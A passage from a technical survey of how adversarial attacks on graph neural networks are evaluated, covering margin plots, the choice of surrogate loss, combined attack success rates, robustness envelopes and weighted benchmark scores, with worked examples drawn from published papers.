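A strongly negative margin may also just reflect changes made after the prediction flipped. In the toy model from the previous section, the target with three neighbours flips after two added edges, at a probability margin of −0.32. With a budget of the target's degree plus two, the attacker can add three more edges and reach −0.84. Nettack continues until its budget runs out, and *The Confidence Trap* describes FGA as making a fixed number of changes. An attack that stopped at the flip would look weaker than either in a margin plot, even if it chose better edges. Comparing attacks by margin is therefore fair only when they have made the same number of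 changes.

The argument fails when the attacker isn't sure what will happen after the attack. The victim may retrain the model, or the attacker may have computed the changes on a surrogate, and in either case a small difference between the models could undo a flip at −0.05. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* also notes that low-confidence predictions generally get a manual check. If a credit-scoring model barely accepts a fraudster, a human might review the application, so it would be worth adding a few more fake connections to make the model confident in its mistake.

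A near miss doesn't help the attacker, but it matters to whoever is evaluating the model. A target left with a margin of 0.03 suggests that a slightly better attack or a slightly larger budget would have succeeded.

### PR-BCD and Nettack, target by target

Geisler and colleagues compared PR-BCD with Nettack mainly by plotting the margin of each target. They attacked targets on Cora and Citeseer with budgets from a tenth of the target's degree to the full degree. The victim models were a GCN, PPRGo (a GNN for very large graphs), and a defended version of PPRGo that gives less weight to outlying neighbours. From the Cora plots, they concluded that PR-BCD seemed slightly stronger on all three models at every budget.

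They also gave success rates and noted the trade-off. A success rate depends less on how the margins were distributed before the attack, which helps when the models differ, but it is less fine-grained than the margins.

The success rates are consistent with their reading of the Cora plots. PR-BCD has the higher rate in all 12 Cora comparisons, for example 64.2% to 53.3% on the GCN at a budget of half the degree. On Citeseer it leads in seven of 12. Nettack leads on the Citeseer GCN at all four budgets, but by only 0.8 percentage points each time. The rates are consistent with 120 outcomes (40 targets for each of three random seeds), so each of those leads is a single target. When success rates are this close, the margins are better evidence because they show whether one attack also produced lower margins on the remaining 119 targets.

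PR-BCD also had an advantage in this experiment because it computed its changes on the victim model, while Nettack used its own simplified GCN. That may be why Nettack kept up with PR-BCD on the GCN but fell behind on the defended PPRGo, where it flipped 31.7% of the Cora targets at the full-degree budget and PR-BCD flipped 41.7%. Lower margins show which attack did more damage in a given setting, but part of the difference may come from what the attacker knew.

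### What recent papers report

Recent papers often use margins, but mostly to run the experiment rather than to report its results. GOttack (2025) used margins to choose half of its targets and then compared the attacks by misclassification rate. Ngo and colleagues define the margin and use it to select 20 of their 50 targets, and their main tables likewise list misclassification rates. Reporting the margins would take little extra computation, because the model already has to compute a score for every class to determine whether an attack succeeded.

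The spread reported in these tables shows how much the success rate varied between runs, not how much margins varied between targets. For example, Ngo and colleagues give Nettack's rate on the Cora GCN as 29.60 ± 0.05, where the 0.05 is apparently a fraction, meaning five percentage points.

*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) introduces SepAttack, which maximises the runner-up's logit minus the true class's logit. This is the negative of the logit margin, but the paper compares SepAttack with Nettack by success rate. SepAttack has the highest rate in all 20 settings. On Cora, at the largest budget for direct attacks, it flipped 23.0% of the targets and Nettack flipped 19.5%. Margins would have been especially useful here because each attack failed on more than three quarters of the targets. They could show whether SepAttack also brought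 the targets it failed to flip closer to the boundary or only gained a few extra flips.

*ATEX-CF* (2026) uses attacks to help explain a GNN's predictions, and one of its proofs concerns the edges with the largest effect on the logit margin. But when the paper compares GOttack's edges with the explanations, it splits 280 cases into 225 successes and 55 failures, regardless of how far the flipped predictions crossed the decision boundary.

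*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) includes a case study of an attack that adds new nodes to the graph. It uses t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to show one target moving from its own class's cluster into another. Because t-SNE does not reliably preserve distances, the length of the move does not measure how decisively the prediction changed. The target's margin before and after the attack would have measured this directly, and a plot of the margins for all the targets would have shown whether this one was typical.

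## Why can an attack on a whole graph raise the loss without lowering accuracy?

A global attack has one budget for the whole graph, so the attacker has to choose which nodes to target. A gradient-based attack changes the edges that raise its loss fastest, so this choice depends on the loss function. Accuracy can't serve as the loss because it stays constant until a prediction flips, which leaves no useful gradient. Attackers instead maximise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Many global attacks use cross-entropy averaged over the nodes. The cross-entropy for one node is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class.

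Geisler and colleagues often saw the cross-entropy rise without any fall in accuracy when they attacked large graphs. The slope of the cross-entropy explains why. If an attack lowers the true class's logit slightly, the loss rises by $1-p_y$ times that amount. The slope is 0.05 for a correctly classified node with $p_y=0.95$ and 0.95 for a misclassified node with $p_y=0.05$. The same small change in logit therefore raises the loss 19 times as much at the misclassified node, but it doesn't lower accuracy because that node is already wrong.

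A local attack can't waste its budget on other nodes in this way, so cross-entropy is often good enough, but it can still fail with three or more classes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a non-graph example in which an input has logits of 1, 0 and 0 and the first class is the true one. The allowed change that maximises cross-entropy gives logits of 0.2, 0 and 0, so the prediction is still correct. Another allowed change gives about 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, which flips the prediction even though the true class has a slightly higher probability than after the first change (0.40 instead of 0.38).

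### Which nodes the attack changes

Geisler and colleagues tested this on PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, with a single-layer GCN and a budget of 1% of the edges. They plotted the clean margins of all test nodes next to the margins of the attacked nodes before and after the attack. With cross-entropy, the attack used much of its budget on nodes whose margins were already negative. When the loss was the hyperbolic tangent of the margin, the attack concentrated on nodes close to the decision boundary.

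They also tracked PGD attacks step by step on single-layer GCNs with directed edges, so that each changed edge affected only one node. With cross-entropy, accuracy fell at first and then recovered almost to its clean level, while the loss kept rising. The attack probably shifted budget gradually from edges that had flipped correct predictions to edges at misclassified nodes, which have larger gradients. In a similar experiment on Citeseer with a budget of 0.1% of the edges, the attacked nodes were so concentrated at a margin of −1 that the plotting software couldn't fit a density curve.

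The effect was weaker with undirected edges and more layers. An undirected edge changes the input to both nodes it connects, and additional layers spread the change to their neighbours. An attack aimed at a misclassified node therefore also disturbs correctly classified ones.

### Four losses and a budget of three edges

Let $m$ be a node's logit margin, and let $V^+$ be the set of nodes that the model currently classifies correctly. The four main losses are

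$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cross-entropy} &= -\ln p_y,\\
\text{Carlini-Wagner} &= \min(-m,0),\\
\text{masked cross-entropy} &= \frac{1}{|V^+|}\sum_{v\in V^+}-\ln p_{v,y},\\
\text{tanh margin} &= \tanh(-m).
\end{aligned}$$

An attack averages cross-entropy, the Carlini-Wagner loss and the tanh margin over all the nodes. Masked cross-entropy leaves out the misclassified ones. The Carlini-Wagner loss, which comes from work on image classifiers, stops rising once a node is misclassified, but its gradient with respect to the margin is the same for every correctly classified node. The gradient of the tanh margin is largest at the decision boundary and smaller on either side of it.

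In this example, five nodes in a two-class problem have probability margins of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, −0.3 and −0.5. Flipping the predictions for the first three takes 1, 2 and 5 edge changes respectively, and the budget is 3. The last four columns show how fast each node's loss rises as its logit margin falls, before dividing by the number of nodes.

| Node | Margin | Edges to flip | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | Masked cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
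|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −0.3 | already wrong | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 5 | −0.5 | already wrong | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

Suppose the attacker always uses the next edge on the node with the largest slope. With cross-entropy, the first edge goes to node 5. This makes node 5's slope even larger, so the other two edges go there too and no prediction flips. With the Carlini-Wagner loss, the first three nodes tie for the largest slope, and the attacker could use the whole budget on node 3 without flipping it. With masked cross-entropy, the attacker flips node 1, which then drops out of the loss, and uses the remaining two edges to flip node 2.

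With the tanh margin, the attacker also starts with node 1. But if that node's margin is now −0.05, the slope of the loss there is 0.99, so the attacker targets node 1 again before moving on to node 2. This makes the tanh margin less suitable for an attack that commits to one edge at a time.

Suppose the cross-entropy attack lowers node 5's true-class probability from 0.25 to 0.01, and the masked attack leaves nodes 1 and 2 with margins of −0.05.

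| | Clean graph | Cross-entropy attack | Masked attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Mean cross-entropy | 0.73 | 1.37 | 0.81 |
| Mean margin | 0.06 | −0.036 | −0.020 |
| Mean margin of nodes 1–3 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Mean margin of nodes 4–5 | −0.40 | −0.64 | −0.40 |

By mean loss and by mean margin, the attack that flipped nothing looks stronger than the one that flipped two nodes out of three.

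### When following the loss gives the best attack

Geisler and colleagues require that a loss for global attacks have two properties: no gradient on misclassified nodes, and a larger gradient on correctly classified nodes the closer they are to the decision boundary. Cross-entropy lacks the first property, and the Carlini-Wagner loss lacks the second. Masked cross-entropy has both when there are two classes, but with more classes it has the second only approximately, because the true class's probability no longer determines the margin.

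They prove that an attacker who takes the nodes in the order given by such a loss flips as many as the budget allows, under two assumptions. The first is that attacking one node doesn't affect another. The second, the simplification mentioned earlier, is that the number of edges needed to flip a node depends only on its margin and rises with it. The loss then puts the nodes that need the fewest edges first. If another plan included a node that needs more edges and left out one that needs fewer, swapping them would give the same number of flips without using more edges, so no other plan can flip more nodes.

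The second assumption matters less for small budgets, because on Cora ML, the version of Cora they use, each of the 22.9% of nodes with the lowest margins needed exactly one edge change to be misclassified. The order of those nodes makes no difference, so the loss only has to keep the attack away from confidently classified nodes and nodes that are already misclassified.

### Why masking helps little with projected gradient descent

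Masked cross-entropy worked well in greedy attacks, which flip the edges with the largest gradients, but with PGD it barely improved on ordinary cross-entropy. Geisler and colleagues attribute this partly to how PGD enforces the budget.

If the flip probabilities add up to more than the budget after a gradient step, PGD subtracts the same amount from all of them and keeps each one between 0 and 1. Once a node is misclassified, masked cross-entropy gives its edges no gradient, but PGD still subtracts from their probabilities.

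Suppose a node is misclassified when the probability of an edge flip exceeds 0.5. At each step, the gradient update adds 0.10 if the node is still correctly classified, and a correction then subtracts 0.04 in either case. Starting from 0.49, the probability goes to 0.55, 0.51, 0.47, 0.53 and back to 0.49, so the node keeps crossing the decision boundary. The Carlini-Wagner loss has the same problem. On PubMed, accuracy under that loss oscillated around 70% after the first 25 steps.

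For PGD, Geisler and colleagues therefore replaced the two properties with looser ones. The loss should level off for confidently misclassified nodes, and its gradient should be largest near the decision boundary, on both sides. The tanh margin satisfies both, so the attack keeps pushing a node that has just become misclassified until it is safely past the boundary.

### How large the gains are

The paper describes the gain from better losses variously as 100%, more than 200% and a doubling of the attack's strength. Its accuracy table for an undefended GCN on Cora ML is more exact. The GCN classified 82.7% of the test nodes correctly on the clean graph, and the columns show its accuracy, in percent, after attacks on different shares of the edges.

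| Loss | Greedy, 1% | Greedy, 10% | Greedy, 25% | PGD, 1% | PGD, 10% | PGD, 25% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy | 81.4 | 73.6 | 66.0 | 81.5 | 72.0 | 61.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 81.4 | 70.9 | 56.8 | 81.8 | 75.1 | 66.6 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 79.5 | 64.1 | 50.9 | 80.8 | 73.6 | 66.0 |
| Tanh margin | 80.1 | 65.3 | 54.1 | 79.7 | 66.2 | 53.7 |

In the greedy attack with a 10% budget, masked cross-entropy lowered accuracy by 18.6 percentage points, about twice the 9.1 points for ordinary cross-entropy. With PGD, the tanh margin lowered accuracy 2.5 times as much as cross-entropy at a 1% budget, but only 1.5 times as much at 10% and 1.4 times at 25%. Masked cross-entropy lowered accuracy less than ordinary cross-entropy at the two larger budgets.

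The ranking of the losses also depended on the victim model. Geisler and colleagues applied the same altered graphs to models with defences. When PGD had changed 10% of the edges, cross-entropy lowered accuracy more than the tanh margin did on all three models that give less weight to outlying neighbours. Soft Median GDC's accuracy, for example, was 74.5% with cross-entropy and 75.8% with the tanh margin. Nodes misclassified by only a small margin may not stay misclassified on such models, which would favour a loss that keeps increasing the margin after a node is misclassified.

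The best loss can also change with the budget. On the arXiv citation graph of 169,343 papers, a smooth variant of the Carlini-Wagner loss became slightly more effective than the tanh margin once the budget exceeded 7.5% of the edges. Geisler and colleagues suspect that an attacker with a very large budget does better by starting with the nodes the model classifies confidently, which are the hardest to flip.

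### Other ways to redirect the budget

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) address wasted budget in poisoning attacks in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*. They point out that the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the true class's probability $p_y$ has size $1/p_y$, which is 10 for a node with a probability of 0.1 and 2.5 for one with 0.4. This fourfold difference overstates the bias toward low-probability nodes, because the softmax makes a low probability harder to lower further. The derivative with respect to the true class's logit has size $1-p_y$, which is 0.9 for the first node and 0.6 for the second, a ratio of only 1.5.

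GraD, the attack by Liu and colleagues, minimises the average $p_y$. The slope of $p_y$ with respect to the logit of class $y$ is $p_y(1-p_y)$, which is largest at $p_y=0.5$, and their own plot shows larger gradients for nodes of middling confidence. This contradicts their statement that the loss makes all nodes equally important. With two classes, $p_y=\tfrac12\left(1+\tanh\tfrac m2\right)$, so GraD's loss is the tanh margin loss with $m/2$ in place of $m$, up to scale and a constant.

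With 5% of the edges changed on Cora, a GCN's accuracy was 71.4% after GraD and 75.8% after Metattack. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because Metattack also differentiates through the training process and GraD does not.

Han, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Aware Untargeted Poisoning Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, ran a cleaner test by keeping Metattack and changing only how much each node counts in its loss. They multiply each node's loss by

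$$w=\alpha e^{-\beta m^2},$$

which is largest at the boundary. On Cora they set $\beta$ to 1 and $\alpha$ to 4.5 for positive margins and 1 for negative ones. A node with a logit margin of 0.5 then has a weight of 3.5, one at 2 has 0.08 and one at −2 has 0.02.

With 5% of the edges changed, the weights lowered a GCN's accuracy from 76.6% to 67.0% on Cora and from 71.5% to 62.6% on Citeseer, but only from 77.2% to 76.6% on the political blogs. These results may slightly overstate the gains, since Han and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by searching for the strongest attack. The weights helped less when Metattack already used the Carlini-Wagner loss, and on Citeseer with a 10% budget they made that attack slightly weaker.

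### The same gap in attacks on features

Ma, Ding and Mei, in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), had found a similar gap when changing node features instead of edges. Their attacker can't see the model's parameters or predictions, and may alter only 1% of all nodes, excluding the best-connected ones. Their first method for choosing which nodes to alter scores each node by how likely short random walks from all the other nodes are to end there, which approximates how much the node's features influence the rest of the graph.

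Ma and colleagues attacked a GCN on Citeseer with feature changes of increasing size. The loss rose almost linearly, while accuracy fell at first but soon levelled off. They attribute this to diminishing returns, because nodes with high scores often influence the same neighbours, and each neighbour can become misclassified only once.

Suppose node A influences ten other nodes, B influences nine of the same ten, and C influences five others. Choosing A and B gives the highest total influence, 19, but can flip only ten nodes. Choosing A and C gives a total of 15 and can flip 15 nodes.

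The corrected method, GC-RWCS, picks nodes one at a time. After each pick, it excludes the chosen node's neighbours and stops counting the nodes that the pick already influences strongly. As the feature changes grew, GC-RWCS lowered accuracy more than any other method tested, although it raised the loss the least. In the main experiment on Citeseer, where the attacker could not choose the top 10% of nodes by degree, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 69.9% with the original scores and to 65.1% with the corrected ones. On Cora, however, choosing the nodes with the most links worked about as well against a GCN, with accuracy at 78.2% compared with 78.5% for the corrected scores.

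Geisler and colleagues call this finding largely unrelated to theirs, because Ma and colleagues changed features and studied how to spread the attacked nodes over the graph. One attack does waste effort on nodes that were misclassified from the start, and the other on nodes it has already flipped. But in both cases the loss and the error count diverge for the same reason, which is that the loss keeps rising after a node is misclassified, while the error count does not.

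### Splitting the margins

A low mean cross-entropy limits how many nodes can be misclassified. A misclassified node has a true-class probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$. If the mean loss is 0.2, at most 29% of the nodes can be misclassified. A high mean doesn't show that many nodes are misclassified, because the loss on a single node has no upper limit. Lowering an already misclassified node's true-class probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to the total loss, about as much as causing 23 new misclassifications by lowering each node's probability from 0.55 to 0.45.

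The mean probability margin is harder to distort, since no margin can fall below −1. A mean of −0.4 implies that at least 40% of the nodes are misclassified. But many results have a mean near zero, which implies almost nothing about accuracy.

Margins are more informative when plotted separately for nodes that the model classified correctly on the clean graph and nodes that it misclassified. After the attack, the share of margins below zero in the first group gives the new errors, and the share above zero in the second gives the errors that the attack accidentally corrected. The fall in accuracy is the first share minus the second, each weighted by its group's fraction of all nodes. Budget used to lower the second group's already negative margins does not reduce accuracy, as in the last row of the five-node results.

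For poisoning attacks, randomness in retraining also moves some nodes between the groups. Averaging over several clean models would show which nodes are reliably classified correctly and which were classified correctly in one run by chance.

Pushing a misclassified node further is wasted only if the attacker wants to lower accuracy. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) redirects payments to different accounts to attack models that detect money laundering. The attack optimises a surrogate loss, samples several altered graphs and keeps the one on which the model has the lowest area under the precision-recall curve. This measure depends on how the model ranks cases by suspicion, across all thresholds, so pushing an already overlooked criminal case further down the ranking can still lower the score.

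## What do papers mean by a worst case, and how do they report it?

Many papers also report a worst case, because averages over nodes can mislead. They use the term for at least four quantities. Some describe the worst outcome for the defender and others the worst for the attacker, so readers have to check which one a paper means.

### Four quantities with the same name

Let $M_v(A')$ be the margin of node $v$ on an altered graph $A'$, and let $\Phi_\Delta$ be the set of all graphs within the budget. For each target, each tested attack $a \in \mathcal A$ produces a graph $A'_a$. The success rate of attack $a$ in run $r$ is $S_{a,r}$, where a run is one combination of data split and random seed.

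| Worst case | Formula | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Most damaging change for one node | $\min_{A'\in\Phi_\Delta}M_v(A')$ | Defender |
| Strongest of several attacks on one node | $\min_{a\in\mathcal A}M_v(A'_a)$ | Defender |
| Node on which one attack does worst | $\max_{v\in T}M_v(A'_a)$ | Attacker |
| Worst run for one attack | $\min_r S_{a,r}$ | Attacker |

Strictly, the worst-case margin is the margin after the most damaging change the budget allows. It depends on the model, the node and the budget, not on the attack used. An exact search is impractical, so papers usually report the margin under the strongest of several attacks. This margin is never below the true worst case and may be well above it. Certificates give a lower bound on the true worst case.

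In *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2024) define a model's adversarial risk as an average, the expected change in its output over graphs close to the original. They state that a bound on this average also guarantees worst-case robustness, but that doesn't follow in general. A paper in the Cora citation graph has 2,707 possible one-edge changes to its own edges. If 27 of them flip its prediction, a random change succeeds 1% of the time, while an attacker who finds one of the 27 always succeeds.

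The node on which an attack does worst shows its limits. Ngo and colleagues report similar results for groups of nodes, which are more stable than results for a single node. Even without a defence, their seven attacks caused only 5% to 28% of the targets with the most links to be misclassified.

The worst run shows how badly an attack can do by chance. In a paper about a defence, the worst run is the one in which the attack succeeds most often, so the formula uses a maximum instead of a minimum. Results can vary widely between runs. On Squirrel, a network whose linked nodes often belong to different classes, Ngo and colleagues' simple baseline L¹D-RND flipped 24.93% of a GCN's predictions on average with one edge change, with a standard deviation of 33.09 points. Because success rates lie between 0% and 100%, a standard deviation that large requires at least one run above 60% and at least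 one below 14%.

### When two attacks flip different nodes

Suppose attack A flips the predictions for nodes 1 to 6 out of ten, and attack B flips those for nodes 4 to 9. Each has a success rate of 60%, but at least one attack succeeds on 90% of the nodes. If these are local attacks, an attacker who has both can use whichever one works on a given node, so the defender should expect nine flipped predictions.

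Let $F_{a,v}$ be 1 if attack $a$ flips node $v$ and 0 otherwise. The order of averaging and taking the maximum makes the difference:

$$\frac1{|T|}\sum_{v\in T}\max_{a\in\mathcal A}F_{a,v}\;\ge\;\max_{a\in\mathcal A}\frac1{|T|}\sum_{v\in T}F_{a,v}.$$

The left side is the union, 90% here, and the right side is the best single attack, 60%.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls the left side attack bundling and recommends it for evaluating defences. The gap can approach 100 percentage points. If each of 100 attacks flips a different one of 100 examples, the best single attack succeeds on 1% of them and the union on 100%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide written mainly for image models, also recommends reporting success per example, but notes that the best single attack often comes very close to the union in practice. Its formula also takes a minimum over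 the examples, which would give the result for one example instead of a rate, but the text makes the intention clear.

A table of success rates gives only a range for the union, which is at least the highest rate and at most the sum of the rates or 100%, whichever is smaller. For one edge change against a GCN on Cora, the highest of the seven evasion rates in Ngo and colleagues' table is 32.13% and the sum is 187%. If all seven attacks had the same targets, the union could be anywhere from 32% to 100%.

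The union measures what the two attacks can do to the model together, so it can't be used to rank them. It would also be 90% if A flipped nodes 1 to 9 and B flipped none. To compare the attacks, one can leave out each attack in turn and count how many nodes the union loses. In the original example, A and B each flip three nodes that the other doesn't, so they tie.

With only two attacks, this unique contribution always ranks them in the same order as the success rate, because the nodes that both attacks flip add equally to both success rates. It becomes more informative with a third attack. Suppose attack C flips nodes 1 to 5, which makes it almost a copy of A.

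| Attack | Nodes flipped | Success rate | Unique nodes, A and B only | Unique nodes, all three | Shared credit, all three |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1–6 | 60% | 3 | 0 | 2.67 |
| B | 4–9 | 60% | 3 | 3 | 4.17 |
| C | 1–5 | 50% | – | 0 | 2.17 |

B now ranks above A, although their success rates are equal. A's unique contribution fell from 3 to 0 only because someone added a similar attack. Unique contributions therefore measure what an attack adds to a particular collection of attacks. The last column reduces this effect by dividing credit for each flipped node equally among the attacks that flip it.

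The union makes sense only if the attacker can choose a different attack for each node. A global attacker must use one altered graph for all nodes. If A and B were global attacks that each used the full budget, the defender's figure would be 60%, because combining their changes could take twice the budget and the changes might interfere with each other. Goodfellow also assumes that the attacker can see which attack worked before using it. In a poisoning attack, the victim's training is partly random, so the attacker should pick the changes that work best on average over several trained models.

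### The envelope

Mujkanovic and colleagues used the strongest of several attacks to check whether published defences work. They sorted 49 defences into categories and chose seven before running any experiments, mostly by how often other papers cited them:

- Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features.
- SVD-GCN replaces the table of edges with an approximation that keeps only its main patterns.
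- ProGNN learns a cleaned-up graph during training.
- GRAND trains on randomly altered features.
- GNNGuard filters edges between dissimilar nodes in every layer.
- RGCN represents each node by a distribution and reduces the influence of uncertain features.
- Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with a softened median.

They compared these defences with an undefended GCN on five splits each of Cora ML and Citeseer, after tuning the GCN and most of the defences to be more robust. The global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. For evasion, they used PGD and a version of FGA that makes all its changes at once. For poisoning, they reused those altered graphs and added Metattack and Meta-PGD, which applies PGD to gradients computed through the training process.

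The local attacks were FGA, PGD, Nettack and greedy brute force. They had 120 targets per split, 20 from each of six degree groups, and budgets of up to twice the target's degree. Greedy brute force tests every possible edge change at the target or its direct neighbours, makes the most damaging one, and repeats until the prediction flips or the budget runs out.

Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted the attacks to each defence where necessary. For example, SVD-GCN's approximation gives unstable gradients and filters out many added edges. During the attack, the researchers replaced this approximation with weights that estimate how much of each edge change will get through the filter. They then tested the attacked graph on the real defence. A first working attack took about three days for SVD-GCN and half an hour for Jaccard-GCN.

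At each budget, they kept the result of the strongest attack. They also counted results from lower budgets, which gives the envelope

$$E(\Delta)=\min_{\Delta'\le\Delta}\ \min_{a\in\mathcal A}\ \mathrm{acc}_a(\Delta'),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_a(\Delta')$ is the adversarial accuracy after attack $a$ with budget $\Delta'$. In this invented example, the numbers are accuracies in percent:

| Budget (share of edges) | Attack P | Attack Q | Lowest at this budget | Envelope |
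|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 78 | 79 | 78 | 78 |
| 2% | 72 | 75 | 72 | 72 |
| 3% | 74 | 73 | 73 | 72 |

Neither attack gets down to 72 at a budget of 3%, but an attacker who may change 3% of the edges can still use P's graph with 2% changed, so the envelope never rises as the budget grows. Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested each defence on the altered graphs that had worked best against the other defences, but this rarely lowered the envelope by much.

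The strongest local attack can be chosen once per budget or separately for each node. In the ten-node example, the first method flips 60% of the nodes and the second flips 90%. The paper evaluates local attacks by the share of targets still classified correctly, then takes the strongest attack for each budget. Read literally, that means one attack for all the targets. But when the paper counts which local attack was strongest, it credits each target to the attack that flipped it with the fewest changes and splits the credit in a tie. It does not state explicitly which method produced the local envelopes. If it was one attack per budget, the envelopes understate what an attacker who chooses separately for each node could do.

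### How far the defences fell

The fitted attacks lowered estimated robustness by 40% on average compared with attacks that ignored the defence. This is a relative fall in the area under the envelope, not 40 percentage points of accuracy. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN under global attacks. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their original papers reported.

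SVD-GCN did worst. On Cora ML, its accuracy fell to 9% after an evasion attack that changed 5% of the edges, and to 24% after a poisoning attack that changed 2.5%. In global evasion, it scored between 0.25 and 0.30 under attacks designed for the other models but 0.02 under attacks designed for it, on a scale where 0 matches a model that ignores the graph and 1 is perfect accuracy. Testing it only on graphs altered to attack the other models would have badly overestimated its worst-case accuracy.

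Greedy brute force was usually the strongest local attack, although PGD and Nettack sometimes beat it, especially in poisoning. For most targets, several attacks tied for the smallest number of changes. PGD was almost always the strongest global evasion attack, and Metattack and Meta-PGD were the strongest in global poisoning.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats an attack without gradients beating one with gradients as a warning sign on image models. This is less surprising on graphs, since gradients can be a poor guide to the effect of changing a whole edge. Greedy brute force also searches much more than PGD. For a target with four links among the 2,485 papers of Cora ML, it tests about 12,400 possible changes before making each one. Mujkanovic and colleagues list PGD settings of 200 gradient steps and 100 sampled graphs for the GCN.

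Part of the 40% fall may also come from trying more attacks. In the local experiments, the attack that ignored the defence was always Nettack, while the result for attacks fitted to the defence came from the strongest of several. This makes it hard to tell how much of the fall came from fitting the attacks and how much from trying more of them. It doesn't weaken the evidence against the defences, because a successful attack proves a weakness however long it took to find.

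Ngo and colleagues found only marginal differences between PR-BCD computed on a fixed surrogate and on the defended model. This is compatible with the work of Mujkanovic and colleagues, who warn that PGD applied directly to a defence may be weak. Running a standard attack on a defended model is a much weaker test than redesigning the attack around the defence.

### Weighted scores in the Graph Robustness Benchmark

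An envelope discards every result except the strongest. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, keep all the results but give more weight to the strongest. To score a defence, they sort its accuracies under $n$ attacks from lowest to highest, $s_1\le s_2\le\dots\le s_n$, and compute

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n s_i/i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^n 1/i^2}.$$

To score an attack, one paper sorts the accuracies of the defended models from highest to lowest and gives the most robust defence the most weight. It also reports a plain average and an average of the three most extreme results.

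Their example leaderboard covers attacks that add new nodes to an academic network of 659,574 nodes. One of the models is a graph attention network (GAT), a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Its accuracy was 68.02% without an attack, about 66.2% under three of the attacks, 63.58% under SPEIT and 56.63% under TDGIA. The published averages are reproducible only if the result without an attack is counted as a sixth entry, in which case the TDGIA result has 67% of the weight.

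| Summary of the GAT's results | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation over ten repeats |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average | 64.46 | 1.13 |
| Average of the three lowest | 62.11 | 2.26 |
| Weighted score | 59.37 | 4.53 |
| Lowest (TDGIA) | 56.63 | 6.75 |

Summaries are noisier the closer they are to the extreme. Nearly all of the noise comes from TDGIA, since one sixth, one third and 67% of the standard deviation of 6.75 almost exactly match the other three standard deviations.

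The weighting also changes the order of the defences. A GAT with layer normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, drops from second of ten by plain average to sixth by weighted score, while a version of RGCN trained on attacked graphs rises from fifth to second.

An attack's weighted score depends mostly on its result against the defence that resists it best, so attacks get similar scores if one defence stops them all. A GAT trained on attacked graphs had 67.93% accuracy without an attack and between 67.69% and 68.04% under the five attacks. TDGIA's lead over SPEIT is therefore only 1.15 points by weighted score, compared with 3.55 by plain average.

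Zheng and colleagues point out that the scores change as people submit new methods. If a new attack lowered the undefended GAT's accuracy to 50%, its weighted score would fall from 59.37 to about 53.7 with no change to the model. So scores from different versions of the leaderboard can't be compared directly.

### More attempts give a worse worst case

A maximum or minimum usually becomes more extreme as the number of attempts grows. If one random start of an attack flips a target with probability $p$, and the starts are independent, then at least one of $k$ starts succeeds with probability

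$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An attack with a 10% chance of success per start has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten starts. It would look stronger than an attack with a 30% chance per start that was run only once, even though the second attack would reach 97% with ten starts.

The attacker may restart the search and keep the best result, but may not choose the victim's random seed. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that some poisoning attacks on ProGNN worked only if the victim trained with the same seed as the model used to compute the changes. They solved this by computing the changes on several models with different seeds. Counting a target as flipped because one of many retrained victims misclassified it would credit the attacker with a lucky seed that no real attacker could choose.

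Extra runs also tend to lower the worst result. Suppose an attack's success rate is normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of five percentage points. The lowest rate in five runs is about 24% on average, and the lowest in 15 is about 21%. Comparing the worst of five runs of one attack with the worst of 15 runs of another could therefore show a three-point gap between two equally good attacks.

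A single extreme value can also hide an attack's typical result. For example, one attack might flip 49 of 50 targets and leave the last with a margin of 0.95, while another flips none and leaves all 50 with margins of 0.90. The second attack would look better if each were judged by the node on which it does worst.

### Quantiles and equal search effort

Quantiles are less sensitive to a single unusual node. About 90% of the targets have margins at or below the 90% quantile. In the example with 50 targets, this quantile is negative for the attack that flipped 49 and 0.90 for the one that flipped none, so it ranks the two attacks correctly. For runs, the corresponding figure is a low quantile of the success rate, which, unlike the minimum, stabilizes as the number of runs grows.

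Estimating a low quantile requires enough data. With five runs, a 10% quantile is hardly different from the minimum, and with Ngo and colleagues' 15 runs it depends mostly on the lowest two. Those 15 runs also come from only five splits, so they contain less information than 15 independent runs would. A quantile also cannot make up for missing attacks, because a stronger attack could lower the margins of every target.

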